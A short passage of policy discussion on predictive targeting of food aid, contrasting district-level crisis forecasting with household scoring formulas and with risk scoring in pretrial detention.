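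However, a drought or a battle affects thousands of households in the same district at once, so the resulting errors don't cancel out. Forecasting for districts removes much of the uncertainty about each household's luck, but not the uncertainty about the events that cause a crisis.

The moral objection is also weaker for food aid than for pretrial detention. Jailing a defendant because similar people committed crimes punishes that person for something that may never happen. Nobody is directly punished when a district gets food because similar districts went hungry, though with a fixed budget another district may go without.

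Different concerns arise when an agency uses a formula to choose families within a district. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Cider* describes software for this purpose, and the UN's formula in Lebanon works similarly. Both estimate present poverty, so Wang and colleagues' argument does not strictly apply to them, but families still face errors that they may be unable to contest. An agency could avoid scoring families by paying every household in a small area, although the same budget would then cover fewer areas.
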